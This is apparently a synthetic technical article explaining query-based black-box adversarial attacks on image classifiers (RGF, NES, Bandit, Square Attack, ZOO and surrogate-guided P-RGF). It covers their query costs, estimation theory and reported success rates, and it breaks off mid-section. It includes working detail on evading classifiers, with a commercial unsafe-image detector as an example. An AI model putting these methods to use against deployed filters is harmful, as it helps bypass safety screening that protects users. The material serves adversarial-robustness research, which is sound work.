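# Random gradient-free, Bandit and Square attacks: query cost, success rate and failure within a fixed query budget

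## What a query-only attack does and how it is scored

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that gives an image one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an image with small, deliberate changes that make the classifier give it the wrong label. An attacker who has the network's weights can compute which changes will work, but one who can only submit images and read the returned scores has to find them by trial and error. Each submission is one query, meaning one evaluation of the target model on one input.

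Three query-only attacks recur in the literature. Random gradient-free estimation (RGF) tries a batch of random directions and combines the results into an estimate of which way to change the image. The Bandit attack keeps a running estimate of that direction and corrects it slightly at every step. Square Attack recolours a random square of the image and keeps the change if the scores move towards a wrong label, without estimating a direction. On ordinary classifiers, all three usually change the label within a few hundred or a few thousand queries, but each runs out of queries on some images.

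The query budget caps the number of queries an attack can make, and stands in for limits on the attacker's time and money. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Clarifai's commercial detector of not-safe-for-work images. After the first 2,500 predictions, the detector cost at least $2.40 per thousand, so an attack that needed a million queries would have cost about $2,400. Research papers usually allow 10,000 queries per image, which would cost roughly $24 at that price.

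### The radius and the margin

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) gives the now-common definition of the task. An image x is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, with three per pixel if it is in colour. The classifier returns a score for each class and assigns the image the label with the highest score. The attack starts from an image that the classifier labels correctly. It succeeds if it finds a valid image within a distance ε of the original that the classifier labels differently.

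That distance ε is the perturbation radius, and what it limits depends on the norm used to measure distance. The l-infinity norm caps the change to any single colour value. A radius of 0.05, a common choice, lets each value move by 5% of its range, or about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The l2 norm caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest barely change. The l2 radius varies between papers. Andriushchenko and colleagues use 5, while *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) uses the square root of 0.001·d, or about 16.4 for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels. An l2 success rate from one of these papers is therefore a poor guide to the other's.

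To know whether it is getting anywhere, an attack needs a number that falls as the label gets closer to changing. The usual one is the margin:

margin = (score of the true class) − (highest score among the other classes)

Suppose a classifier knows three animals and the photograph shows a cat.

| Image | Cat | Dog | Fox | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.50 | cat |
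| After some changes | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.28 | +0.22 | cat |
| After more changes | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.44 | −0.03 | fox |

The margin more than halves between the first two rows while the label stays the same. An attacker with score access can see that progress, but one with label-only access sees only the last column. The highest-scoring wrong class also changes from dog to fox, which doesn't matter in an untargeted attack because any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of such attacks, defines the targeted margin as the highest score among all classes except the target, minus the target's score. If the attacker wanted "dog", the last row would be a failure with a margin of 0.44 − 0.15 = 0.29.

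Papers define the margin slightly differently. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, fix the reference class at the start and count a negative margin as success, as in the table. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, subtract the second-highest score from the highest, whichever classes those are. The two definitions agree while the label is still right. Once the label changes, the second margin rises again instead of going negative, so the attacker also has to check the label.

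The same approach works for a detector with only two answers. Clarifai's returned a single probability p that an image was unsafe, and the user of such a detector chooses a cut-off, say 0.8, at or above which to block the image. The attacker then tries to lower p − 0.8. The decision threshold, the value at which the model's decision changes, is 0.8 on the detector's own scale and zero on the shifted one. With a cut-off of 0.5, the shifted score reaches zero at the same point as the ordinary margin, p − (1 − p). With a cut-off of 0.8, an image at 0.75 already gets through even though "unsafe" outscores "safe" by 0.75 to 0.25, so an attacker who kept trying to lower the ordinary margin would waste queries.

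### Moving the image without a gradient

For someone who does have the weights, the standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient of the margin is a list of d slopes, one for each colour value, giving how fast the margin rises as that value rises. Each round of PGD takes a step against the gradient and then returns to the allowed region:

new x = Π[x − η·s]

Here s is the direction taken from the gradient, η is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the ball of radius ε back to the nearest point inside it. Under the l2 norm, s is the gradient scaled to length one, and Π shrinks the total change if it has grown longer than ε. Under l-infinity, s keeps only the sign of each slope, so every colour value moves by exactly η, and Π clips. Take a value that starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.05 and η = 0.02. Three steps upwards would bring it to 0.52, 0.54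 and 0.56, and the projection cuts the last of these to 0.55. (Many papers raise a loss instead of lowering the margin. Their formula has a plus sign and otherwise works the same way.)

Computing a gradient requires working backwards through the network's weights, which an attacker cannot do when a service returns only scores. The attacker can instead use the gradient of another model whose weights they have, estimate the gradient from the target's scores, or use a search rule that does not need a gradient.

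The paper that introduced the Bandit attack, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, starts from the simplest estimate, the finite difference. Nudge the image by a small amount δ in some direction v, and see how much the loss L changes:

slope along v ≈ [L(x + δv) − L(x)] / δ

A smaller δ gives a more accurate slope in principle, but it also makes the measured difference smaller and easier for rounding and noise to swamp, so the attacker has to tune it. To get the whole gradient, the attacker nudges each colour value separately. Inception-v3, a widely used classifier, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, which makes 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. A single step of PGD therefore takes 268,204 queries, one for each nudged image and one for the original. A budget of 10,000 queries would run out with less than 4% of the slopes measured.

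An attack can often succeed with a much less accurate gradient. Ilyas and colleagues took 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and perturbed each with a single l-infinity step of size 0.05. They used the correct gradient sign for a randomly chosen fifth of the coordinates and random signs for the rest, so about three in five signs were correct overall. The classifier mislabeled more than 60% of the perturbed images. The important questions are therefore how few queries it takes to estimate a rough gradient, and how rough the estimate can be before the attack stops making progress.

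### ZOO, the starting point

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced finite differences to this field. The name refers to zeroth-order optimisation, or optimisation from function values alone. To estimate a slope, ZOO nudges a colour value up and down and takes the difference between the results. This is more accurate than a one-sided nudge but takes two queries per value, or 536,406 for a full gradient on Inception-v3. ZOO instead picks 128 colour values in each iteration, estimates their slopes with 256 queries, and updates only those.

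For the main test on Inception-v3, Chen and colleagues also cut the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072 by searching over a 32 × 32 × 3 perturbation and enlarging it to the size of the image. With at most 1,500 iterations per image, the untargeted attack succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images. Those iterations involve estimating up to 192,000 slopes at two queries each, so a single image could use up to 384,000 queries, 38 times the budget that later papers settled on. The success rate is also not comparable with those in later work, because ZOO has no fixed radius. It minimises the sum of the squared distance from the original image and a margin-like loss, which favours small changes but does not cap them.

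A smaller search space takes fewer queries to cover, but it may exclude every perturbation that would have worked. In a 32 × 32 × 3 space, ZOO could not get Inception-v3 to mislabel a photograph of a bagel, which the model had labelled correctly with 97.0% confidence, against 1.15% for the runner-up. ZOO then attempted a harder task on the same image, getting it labelled "grand piano", in a space that grew in stages to 128 × 128 × 3. It first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries by the same arithmetic.

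Well-trained networks often give nearly all the probability to one class, as with the bagel. ZOO's loss therefore takes logarithms of the probabilities before subtracting them. The ZOO paper found this essential because it keeps the order of the classes while making the top class less dominant.

Fu and colleagues describe two directions in the work since then. One, which includes RGF and the Bandit attack, estimates gradients from fewer queries. The other, which includes Square Attack, uses random search, proposing a change and keeping it only if the loss falls.

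### Success rates and query counts

The success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack finds an adversarial example within both the radius and the budget. Images that the classifier already gets wrong are normally excluded. Most papers also give the mean and median number of queries over the successful runs only. Zheng and colleagues use the same three figures in their benchmark.

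Leaving out failed runs makes the mean query count misleading. One remedy is the censored mean, which counts each failed run as having used the full budget. The example below uses invented results for two attacks, each run once on the same five images with a budget of 10,000 queries.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 100 | 50 |
| Image 2 | 200 | 150 |
| Image 3 | 300 | 250 |
| Image 4 | fails | 4,000 |
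| Image 5 | fails | 6,000 |
| Success rate | 60% | 100% |
| Mean over successes | 200 | 2,090 |
| Median over successes | 200 | 250 |
| Censored mean | 4,120 | 2,090 |

B is better on every image. A still has the lower median and mean over successes, with a mean less than a tenth of B's, but only because it failed on the two hard images and these figures leave out failures. B has the lower censored mean, and on the three images that both attacks solve it averages 150 queries to A's 200. Andriushchenko and colleagues warn about this bias and recompute some of their averages over images that every attack solved. Ilyas and colleagues similarly include a separate column in the Bandit paper for the images on which the older method succeeded.

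The censored mean is only a lower bound on the true average number of queries needed, because a run that fails at 10,000 queries might have succeeded at 10,001 or never. It also depends on the budget. With a budget of 1,000 in the invented example, both attacks would succeed on 60% of the images, and B's mean over successes would fall to 150. B's censored mean would then be slightly lower than A's, at 490 against 520, whereas with a budget of 10,000 it was far higher.

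Hard images like these also occur outside the example. Zheng and colleagues found that images far from the target's decision boundary needed more queries across the query-based attacks they tested, so an attack that succeeds on more of these images will tend to look slower.

The ranking of attacks can also depend on the radius. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, plotted the performance of rival attacks as curves and found that the curves sometimes cross. Two papers can therefore report correct results at different points and still rank the attacks in opposite order. Wu, Zhou and colleagues argue that a comparison of the Bandit attack and Square Attack has to consider success rate, distance and query count together, and they suggest comparing the area under the curves over a stated range. Few of the results quoted for these attacks are reported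 that way, so the radius and the budget are worth checking before interpreting a difference in averages.

### What one step costs

The three attacks also divide their query budgets very differently. An RGF step needs q + 1 queries, one for the current image and one for each of q random probes. Cheng and colleagues use q = 50, so a step takes 51 queries and a budget of 10,000 allows 196 steps. NES (natural evolution strategies), a closely related method, probes each random direction forwards and backwards, so it needs 2q queries for q directions.

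A Bandit step uses two queries, so the budget allows 5,000 steps. The formula compares the loss at two probe points, and the loss at the current image cancels out. Checking whether the current image's label has already changed would strictly take a third query, because neither probe is the current image.

Square Attack uses one query per step to score the proposed image, so it can test nearly 10,000 proposals. It rejects many of them, leaving the image unchanged. An RGF step always moves the image, in a direction averaged over 50 probes.

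These update rules are still in use. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compare NES, Bandit, Square and a variant that uses the same one-sided differences as RGF. They apply the rules to the internal representation of an image generator instead of to pixels, and their main comparison uses 720 queries per image. At that budget, RGF with 50 probes per step would get 14 steps, the Bandit attack 360, and Square Attack about 720.

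## Random gradient-free estimation: the algorithm and the mathematics of its query cost

RGF is projected gradient descent with the gradient replaced by an estimate from a few random probes. Let f be the number the attacker wants to lower, such as the margin. The attacker draws q random directions u₁, …, u_q, each of length one, nudges the image a small distance σ along each of them, and computes

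ĝ = (1/q) · Σ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x)]/σ · uᵢ

The fraction is a finite-difference estimate of the slope of f along uᵢ. Multiplying uᵢ by this slope gives a large weight to directions along which f rises steeply, gives almost none to those along which f is flat, and reverses those along which f falls.

An image with only two colour values shows how this recovers a gradient. Suppose the true slopes are 3 and 1. A probe along (0.6, 0.8) gives a slope of 2.6 and contributes (1.56, 2.08). A probe along (0.8, −0.6) gives a slope of 1.8 and contributes (1.44, −1.08). Their average is (1.5, 0.5), which is half as long as the gradient but points in the same direction, which is all the attack uses. Two perpendicular probes are enough in two dimensions, but an attack on Inception-v3 commonly uses only 50 probes in 268,203 dimensions.

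### The original analysis

The mathematics comes from general optimisation. In *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, Nesterov (2011) studied how to minimise functions whose gradients are unavailable, for instance because old software returns only function values. Earlier work had proposed a scheme of this form, but without a rate of convergence or rules for choosing its parameters. Nesterov supplied both. The journal version, Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017), has the same title.

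Nesterov's basic method uses one probe per step, with u drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Its estimate is right on average, in the sense that its expected value is the gradient of a slightly blurred version of f, and the blur disappears as σ shrinks. Any single estimate is very noisy, though. Its expected squared length can be n + 4 times that of the true gradient, where n is the number of variables, so the method has to take very short steps. If L is a cap on how quickly the gradient changes from point to point, Nesterov sets the step size to 1/(4(n+4)L). For a convex function (one shaped like a bowl, with no false minima), the expected gap between f and its minimum, averaged over N steps, is then at most

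4(n+4)·L·R²/(N+1) + a term that vanishes as σ shrinks

where R is the distance from the starting point to the minimum. Ordinary gradient descent also has a bound that falls as 1/N, but without the factor n. Nesterov concludes that the random method usually needs at most n times as many steps. An accelerated version needs fewer steps, but still about n times as many as accelerated gradient descent. In a numerical test on a simple quadratic function, gradient descent reached one accuracy level in 83 steps and the random method took 335.5·n on average. Nesterov suggests that the extra factor of four comes from the cautious step size.

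This bound is too loose to give useful predictions for an image attack. A function with gradient cap L starts at most LR²/2 above its minimum, so the bound guarantees an improvement on the starting point only after about 8(n+4) steps, or 2.1 million for Inception-v3. It also assumes convexity, which neural networks lack. Nesterov's result for non-convex functions guarantees only that the gradient eventually becomes small, and the number of steps again grows with n. But an attacker doesn't need to find the minimum and can stop as soon as the margin is negative. The dependence on dimension still carries over to attacks, and it reappears below in a form that applies to a single step.

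### One step, and the size of the probe

In the l2 attack that Cheng and colleagues tested on Inception-v3, a step goes as follows.

1. Query the current image to get f(x).
2. Draw 50 random directions of length one, and query the image nudged by σ along each.
3. Combine the 50 slopes into ĝ.
4. Move the image a distance of 2 in the direction that ĝ indicates.
5. If the total change is now longer than the radius of 16.4, shrink it back to 16.4.

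An l-infinity attack changes steps 4 and 5 as in ordinary PGD. The first query of the next step also shows whether the label has changed.

Cheng and colleagues set the probe length σ to 0.0001·√D, where D is the number of colour values. For Inception-v3, σ is 0.052, which changes a typical colour value by only 0.0001. The longer the probe, the more the curvature of f distorts the measured slope. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) shows that the error is at most Lσ/2. This error matters more in high dimensions because the slope along a random direction is typically only 1/√D of the gradient's length, about 1/518 here, so even a small error can exceed the slope itself. Nesterov's analysis therefore requires the probe length to shrink in proportion to 1/√D.

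Rounding, however, favors larger probes. One step in an ordinary 8-bit image file is 1/255, or about 0.004, which is roughly 40 times the typical change in Cheng and colleagues' probes. If the attacker had to submit 8-bit files, an original image would round back to itself after every probe, and all 50 slopes would be zero.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked DeepSeek-OCR, a model that transcribes images of pages. Their set-up converts every query to 8 bits and then compresses it as a JPEG, so they needed a σ large enough for the probes to survive both steps. The model returns only text, and their f is the similarity between the new transcription and the original. In a pilot, none of the nine pages they finished reached their success threshold, a similarity of 0.05 or less.

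### How well the estimate points

The quality of an estimate depends on its cosine similarity with the true gradient, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Call this cosine c. If the attacker moves a distance η against the estimate, then

new f ≤ old f − η·c·‖∇f‖ + Lη²/2

where ‖∇f‖ is the length of the gradient. Javeri and colleagues still use an inequality of this kind to analyse attackers in their 2026 defence paper. The middle term is the gain from moving downhill and the last is the most that curvature can take back. The step is sure to help if η is less than 2c‖∇f‖/L, so no fixed level of accuracy is needed, but a worse estimate calls for a shorter step. Cheng, Wu and Zhu choose the η that makes the guaranteed drop largest, which gives c²‖∇f‖²/(2L). The drop is proportional to the square of the cosine.

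Theorem 1 of Cheng and colleagues' 2019 paper gives this squared alignment for RGF. They measure the error of an estimate as the expected squared distance between the gradient and ĝ, after rescaling ĝ by whatever constant makes the distance smallest. For very small σ, the error as a share of ‖∇f‖² is one minus

(∇fᵀC∇f)² / { ‖∇f‖² · [ (1 − 1/q)·∇fᵀC²∇f + (1/q)·∇fᵀC∇f ] }

The matrix C is the average of uuᵀ over the random directions and records how the probes spread across the space. For uniform directions it is the identity matrix divided by D, since the squared entries of a unit vector add up to 1 and no entry is favoured. Then ∇fᵀC∇f = ‖∇f‖²/D and ∇fᵀC²∇f = ‖∇f‖²/D², and the expression becomes

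(1/D²) / [ (1 − 1/q)/D² + 1/(qD) ] = q/(D + q − 1)

With D = 268,203 and q = 50, this is 50/268,252, or 0.000186. The cosine is its square root, about 0.014, so the estimate and the gradient are 89.2 degrees apart. The guaranteed drop is 1/5,365 of what the true gradient would give. Raising the cosine to 0.1 would take about 2,700 probes per step, more than a quarter of a 10,000-query budget.

More probes per step improve each estimate but leave fewer steps. The table works this out for Inception-v3 and a budget of 10,000 queries.

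| Probes per step (q) | Steps in the budget | Cosine per step | Squared cosines, summed over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.002 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 909 | 0.006 | 0.034 |
| 50 | 196 | 0.014 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.019 | 0.037 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.061 | 0.033 |

The last column hardly changes except at q = 1, where half the queries go to measuring the current image. For convex functions, Cheng, Wu and Zhu similarly prove that the bound on total queries does not depend on q. Their theory assumes a step length suited to each estimate, but the attacks use a fixed one, so in practice q and η have to be chosen together. In the Bandit paper, Ilyas and colleagues searched for the best NES settings and chose 100 samples per step for l-infinity attacks and 10 for l2.

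Sun and colleagues correctly make the common claim that the number of queries per step with random probes, 2q + 1 in their method, doesn't depend on the size of the image. But the squared alignment in the formula falls in proportion to 1/D, so a larger image generally needs more steps.

### Why a poor estimate can be enough

The last column of the table shows that the whole budget guarantees less than 4% of the drop guaranteed by one ideal gradient step. RGF still succeeded on 97.7% of images in Cheng and colleagues' test on Inception-v3, after 1,309 queries on average. The guarantee assumes the worst curvature consistent with L. If f is closer to linear over the distances involved, the attacker can take much longer steps, and each lowers f in proportion to c instead of c².

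Small gains also add up faster than the errors do, because each estimate contains a small component along the gradient and a large random component. The random components of different steps are nearly perpendicular. If the gradient stayed the same, the total change after t steps would be about as well aligned with it as a single estimate from t·q probes. With steps of length 2, the attack would reach the radius of 16.4 after about 67 steps, or 3,417 queries, and the total change would have a cosine of about 0.11 with the gradient, eight times that of a single step. In a real run, the gradient changes as the attack modifies the image, so the earlier steps become less useful.

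Ilyas and colleagues' one-step test gives an idea of how much alignment with the gradient is needed. It fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images with only a fifth of the gradient signs known. If the slopes roughly follow a bell curve, their perturbation has a cosine of about 0.16 with the gradient. The signs of a single 50-probe RGF estimate would have a cosine of about 0.011, one fifteenth as large. The accumulated figure of 0.11 is much closer to theirs, although the perturbation in their test was also longer, with an l2 norm of 25.9 against 16.4.

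### NES and the limit on blind probing

Ilyas and colleagues, who brought NES to image attacks in their 2018 paper on limited queries, draw Gaussian directions and compute a two-sided version of the estimate:

ĝ = (1/(2qσ)) · Σ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

If f is smooth enough, the error from curvature in Nesterov's analysis shrinks in proportion to σ² for two-sided probes, but only in proportion to σ for one-sided ones. However, two-sided probes use two queries per direction, so fifty queries cover only 25 directions. This lowers the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient from 0.014 to about 0.010.

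In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the extra accuracy did not make up for this. On Inception-v3, NES used 1,718 queries per success and RGF used 1,309. The corresponding figures were 1,081 and 749 on the image classifier VGG-16, and 969 and 673 on ResNet-50, another standard classifier. NES also had a success rate one to two percentage points lower on all three. It was still a large improvement on ZOO. In the 2018 paper, NES made the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label for 99.2% of images, within an l-infinity radius of 0.05. But the median was 11,550 queries, so fewer than half of those targeted attacks would have succeeded within 10,000.

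It is natural to ask whether a cleverer calculation could get more out of the same queries. In the Bandit paper, Ilyas and colleagues show that there is little left to gain. They treat the measured slopes as a system of equations, Ag = y, in which the rows of A are the probe directions, y holds the k measured slopes, and g is the unknown gradient with d entries. With far fewer equations than unknowns, infinitely many gradients fit. The least-squares method picks the shortest:

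least squares: Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y    NES: Aᵀy

The NES and least-squares estimates differ only by the matrix (AAᵀ)⁻¹. The entries of AAᵀ are the inner products between probes. The probes are random directions in a very high-dimensional space, so they are nearly perpendicular. If they are scaled to a length of about one, AAᵀ and its inverse are both close to the identity matrix. NES therefore gives almost the same answer as least squares without solving any equations.

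The theorem bounds the difference between the two estimates' inner products with the true gradient g, which measure how far each estimate extends along g. With probability at least 1 − p, the difference is at most a multiple of √((k/d)·log³(k/p))·‖g‖². This bound is very loose at realistic sizes, although Ilyas and colleagues regard it as informative. For 300,000 dimensions (d) and 100 queries (k), they calculate a maximum difference of 1.25‖g‖². The least-squares estimate's inner product with g cannot exceed ‖g‖², and is typically about (k/d)‖g‖², or 0.0003‖g‖².

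The conclusion still holds, because an intermediate line of their proof bounds the difference relative to the NES inner product itself, and this relative difference is small whenever AAᵀ is close to the identity. Cheng, Wu and Zhu also show that the least-squares direction has an expected squared cosine of exactly q/D. For 50 probes on Inception-v3, that is 50/268,203, compared with 50/268,252 for the simple average, a difference of less than 0.02%.

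Ilyas and colleagues describe two senses in which least squares is optimal. With as many probes as unknowns and Gaussian noise in the measurements, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance. With far fewer probes than unknowns, the shortest least-squares solution has the lowest variance of all the estimators that fit the measurements exactly. Cheng, Wu and Zhu state that once the attacker has measured the slopes along q directions, the best direction to move in is the projection of the gradient onto the space those directions span, which is the least-squares answer.

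The analysis so far takes the probe directions as given and assumes the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. If the gradient is equally likely to point anywhere, any q perpendicular directions capture q/D of its squared length on average. ZOO, which changes one colour value at a time, does as well per direction if it randomly chooses which values to change. An attacker who has some idea of where the gradient points can choose better probes.

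Compressive sensing, a technique from signal processing, can recover a long vector from few measurements if most of its entries are zero in some suitable coordinate system. Ilyas and colleagues checked the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images in raw pixels and two other coordinate systems, and found no significant sparsity in any of them, so this kind of prior knowledge did not help. It is more useful to know that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, that the gradient changes slowly between steps (the Bandit attack uses both facts), and that a surrogate model's gradient may resemble the target's.

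### Probing in a smaller space

The similarity between neighbouring pixels is the easiest of these to build into RGF. Cheng and colleagues draw each random direction on a 50 × 50 × 3 grid and enlarge it to the size of the image by repeating values, so that blocks of about six by six pixels change together. This reduces the number of dimensions to search from 268,203 to d = 7,500.

Theorem 1 applies again with a different C. Let A² now stand for the share of the gradient's squared length that lies inside the smaller space. Then ∇fᵀC∇f = A²‖∇f‖²/d and ∇fᵀC²∇f = A²‖∇f‖²/d², and the squared alignment becomes

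A²·q/(d + q − 1)

The smaller denominator raises the squared alignment, but the factor A² lowers it because these probes cannot detect the part of the gradient outside the space. The restricted version is better if A² exceeds (d + q − 1)/(D + q − 1), which is 7,549/268,252, or about 2.8%. A randomly chosen space of 7,500 dimensions would contain 2.8% of the gradient's squared length on average, so the grid only has to contain more than a random space would. If the grid contained the whole gradient, the squared alignment would rise by a factor of 35.5 and the cosine would reach 0.08.

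Cheng and colleagues compared the two versions on 1,000 ImageNet images at their usual l2 radius and budget. The query counts are means over successful runs.

| Classifier | Plain RGF: success | Plain RGF: queries | Restricted RGF: success | Restricted RGF: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 97.7% | 1,309 | 99.1% | 910 |
| VGG-16 | 99.8% | 749 | 100.0% | 372 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.6% | 673 | 99.7% | 429 |

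The restriction cut queries by 30% on Inception-v3, 50% on VGG-16 and 36% on ResNet-50. Success rates also rose, so the savings cannot be the result of dropping hard images from the average.

A smaller space can also leave out every perturbation that works, as ZOO's 32 × 32 × 3 space probably did for the bagel image. But when Cheng and colleagues restricted RGF's probes to a finer 50 × 50 × 3 grid on Inception-v3, its failure rate within 10,000 queries fell from 2.3% to 0.9%. For most of the images on which plain RGF failed, that grid evidently contained a perturbation that worked, and the restricted search found it within 10,000 queries.

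## Guiding the random probes with a surrogate model

The coarse grid improves RGF by using a general fact about images. An attacker who has a similar classifier, called a surrogate model, has more specific information, because they can use its weights to compute a gradient for the image under attack. The two models differ, so this gradient only roughly matches the target's. Cheng and colleagues' prior-guided RGF (P-RGF) keeps RGF's batch of 50 probes but tilts each one towards the surrogate's gradient.

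Let v be the surrogate's gradient, scaled to length one. Each probe is

uᵢ = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · rᵢ

where rᵢ is a random direction of length one, perpendicular to v. The weight λ is the share of the probe's squared length that lies along v. At λ = 1 every probe is v itself, and at λ = 0.5 every probe is at 45 degrees to it. Setting λ to 1/D gives the same spread of probes as plain RGF. The attacker measures the slope along each probe and averages as before.

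### How far to lean

The best λ depends on α, the cosine similarity between v and the target's true gradient. If α is negative, the attacker can reverse v, so only its size matters. Tilting the probes changes the matrix C in the alignment formula, and the expected squared alignment becomes

s² / [(1 − 1/q)·t + s/q]

with s = λα² + (1 − λ)(1 − α²)/(D − 1) and t = λ²α² + (1 − λ)²(1 − α²)/(D − 1)². Cheng and colleagues maximise this over λ and find three cases.

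| Condition | Best λ |
|---|---|
| α² ≤ 1/(D + 2q − 2) | 0 |
| α² between the two limits | (1 − α²)(α²(D + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2α²Dq − α⁴D(D + 2q − 2) − 1) |
| α² ≥ (2q − 1)/(D + 2q − 2) | 1 |

For Inception-v3 with 50 probes, the attacker ignores the surrogate when α is below 0.0019, and skips the probes and follows the surrogate alone when α is above 0.0192. At that upper limit, the surrogate's gradient is still 88.9 degrees away from the true gradient.

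The next table shows the results of the formulas for a few values of α. For comparison, plain RGF has a cosine of 0.0137 regardless of the surrogate.

| Surrogate's cosine (α) | Best λ | Estimate's cosine at best λ | Estimate's cosine at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.0137 | 0.0044 |
| 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.0138 | 0.0057 |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.0146 | 0.0103 |
| 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.0163 | 0.0151 |
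| 0.050 | 1 | 0.0500 | 0.0496 |

The best λ stays very small over most of the middle range and then rises sharply to 1, so a fixed λ of 0.5 is a poor compromise. It gives a much worse estimate than plain RGF when the surrogate is weak, and when the surrogate is good it uses 50 queries to produce an estimate slightly worse than v.

Such a weak guide can beat 50 random probes because a single random direction typically has a cosine of only 1/518, or 0.0019, with the gradient, and combining 50 of them raises that only about sevenfold (√50). The two limits mean that the attacker ignores the surrogate if the target's slope along v is no steeper than along a typical random direction, and relies on it entirely if the slope is about ten times as steep.

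### Estimating the cosine

The attacker can't compute α directly, because it depends on the unknown gradient. But α is a single number, and much cheaper to estimate than 268,203 slopes:

α = (slope along v) / ‖∇f‖

One probe along v gives the numerator. To estimate the denominator, ‖∇f‖, the attacker measures the slopes along ten fresh random directions. The squared slope along a random direction averages ‖∇f‖²/D, so the attacker multiplies the mean of the ten squared slopes by D and takes the square root. The typical error is about 22% if the slopes roughly follow a bell curve. The gradient's length usually changes slowly during an attack, so Cheng and colleagues estimate it only once every ten steps.

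Suppose the slope along v is 0.05 and the ten random slopes have a root-mean-square of 0.002. The gradient's length is then about 518 × 0.002 = 1.04, and α is about 0.048. This is well above the threshold of 0.0192, so the attacker moves along v without any further probes. Such a step takes about three queries on average, compared with 51 for an ordinary RGF step: one for the current image, one along v, and a tenth of the ten used to measure the random slopes.

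### Results on ImageNet

Cheng and colleagues tested P-RGF on the same 1,000 ImageNet images as plain RGF, with the same l2 radius and query budget. The surrogate was ResNet-152, a deeper network from the same family as the target, ResNet-50. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries over successful runs.

| Classifier | Plain RGF | P-RGF, λ fixed at 0.5 | P-RGF, best λ at each step |
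|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 97.7%, 1,309 | 96.5%, 1,119 | 98.1%, 745 |
| VGG-16 | 99.8%, 749 | 97.8%, 710 | 99.6%, 331 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.6%, 673 | 98.7%, 635 | 99.6%, 265 |

With the best λ, queries fell by 43% on Inception-v3, 56% on VGG-16 and 61% on ResNet-50. A fixed λ of 0.5 lowered the success rate on all three classifiers, and its censored mean is higher than plain RGF's on VGG-16 (914 against 768) and ResNet-50 (757 against 710), despite its apparent query savings. A fixed λ of 0.05 did better, with 1,021 queries and 97.8% success on Inception-v3, but still did much worse than adjusting λ at every step.

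Even with the best λ, the surrogate did little to reduce failures. On Inception-v3 the failure rate went from 2.3% to 1.9%, whereas restricting the probes to the coarse grid had cut it to 0.9%. Using the grid and the surrogate together brought the mean down to 649 queries but left the failure rate at 0.9%. Under the l-infinity norm, with a radius of 0.05, P-RGF cut the mean from 1,565 to 979 queries, but the failure rate rose slightly, from 5.6% to 6.2%. With λ fixed at 0.5, the attack failed on 14.6% of images under the same norm and radius.

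The likely reason is that the surrogate becomes less useful during a run. On Inception-v3, Cheng and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the true gradient fell as the attack went on, and so did the best λ. P-RGF's own estimate stayed better aligned with the true gradient than the surrogate's did. Attacks that need few queries finish while the surrogate still helps, but a long run uses much of its query budget after the surrogate has stopped helping. At that stage P-RGF is close to plain RGF, while an attack that holds λ at 0.5 is considerably worse.

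*Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks Guided by a Transfer-based Prior* (Dong, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the work, reports medians that fit this explanation. On Inception-v3, the median fell by 61%, from 816 to 320 queries, while the mean fell by 43%, so the typical image benefited more than the hard ones did.

### Averaging, and using several surrogates

Tilting the probes has a drawback. When they all lean heavily towards v, their measured slopes are nearly equal, so the average gives similar weight to helpful and unhelpful random components. Dong and colleagues add a second method, gradient averaging, which avoids this. The attacker makes an ordinary RGF estimate with untilted probes, scales it to length one, and mixes it with the surrogate's gradient:

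ĝ = μ·v + (1 − μ)·(RGF estimate)

The best μ is approximately α/(α + β), where β is the cosine of the RGF estimate, or 0.0137 for Inception-v3. This weights the surrogate direction v and the RGF estimate in proportion to their cosines with the true gradient. For α = 0.01, μ is 0.42 and the mixture has a cosine of 0.0169, against 0.0146 for tilted probes. When μ exceeds about 0.59, which here corresponds to α above about 0.0193, the attacker skips the random probes and follows v. This loses little information, since at α = 0.05 another 50 queries would raise the cosine only to 0.052.

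On ImageNet, the better estimate made little practical difference. Against Inception-v3, averaging took a mean of 735 queries and tilting took 745. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel images. Against a ResNet-50, averaging took 173 queries, tilting 268 and plain RGF 460, all with 99.9% success.

The choice of surrogate mattered more than the way of mixing it in. Dong and colleagues compared several choices, using tilted probes:

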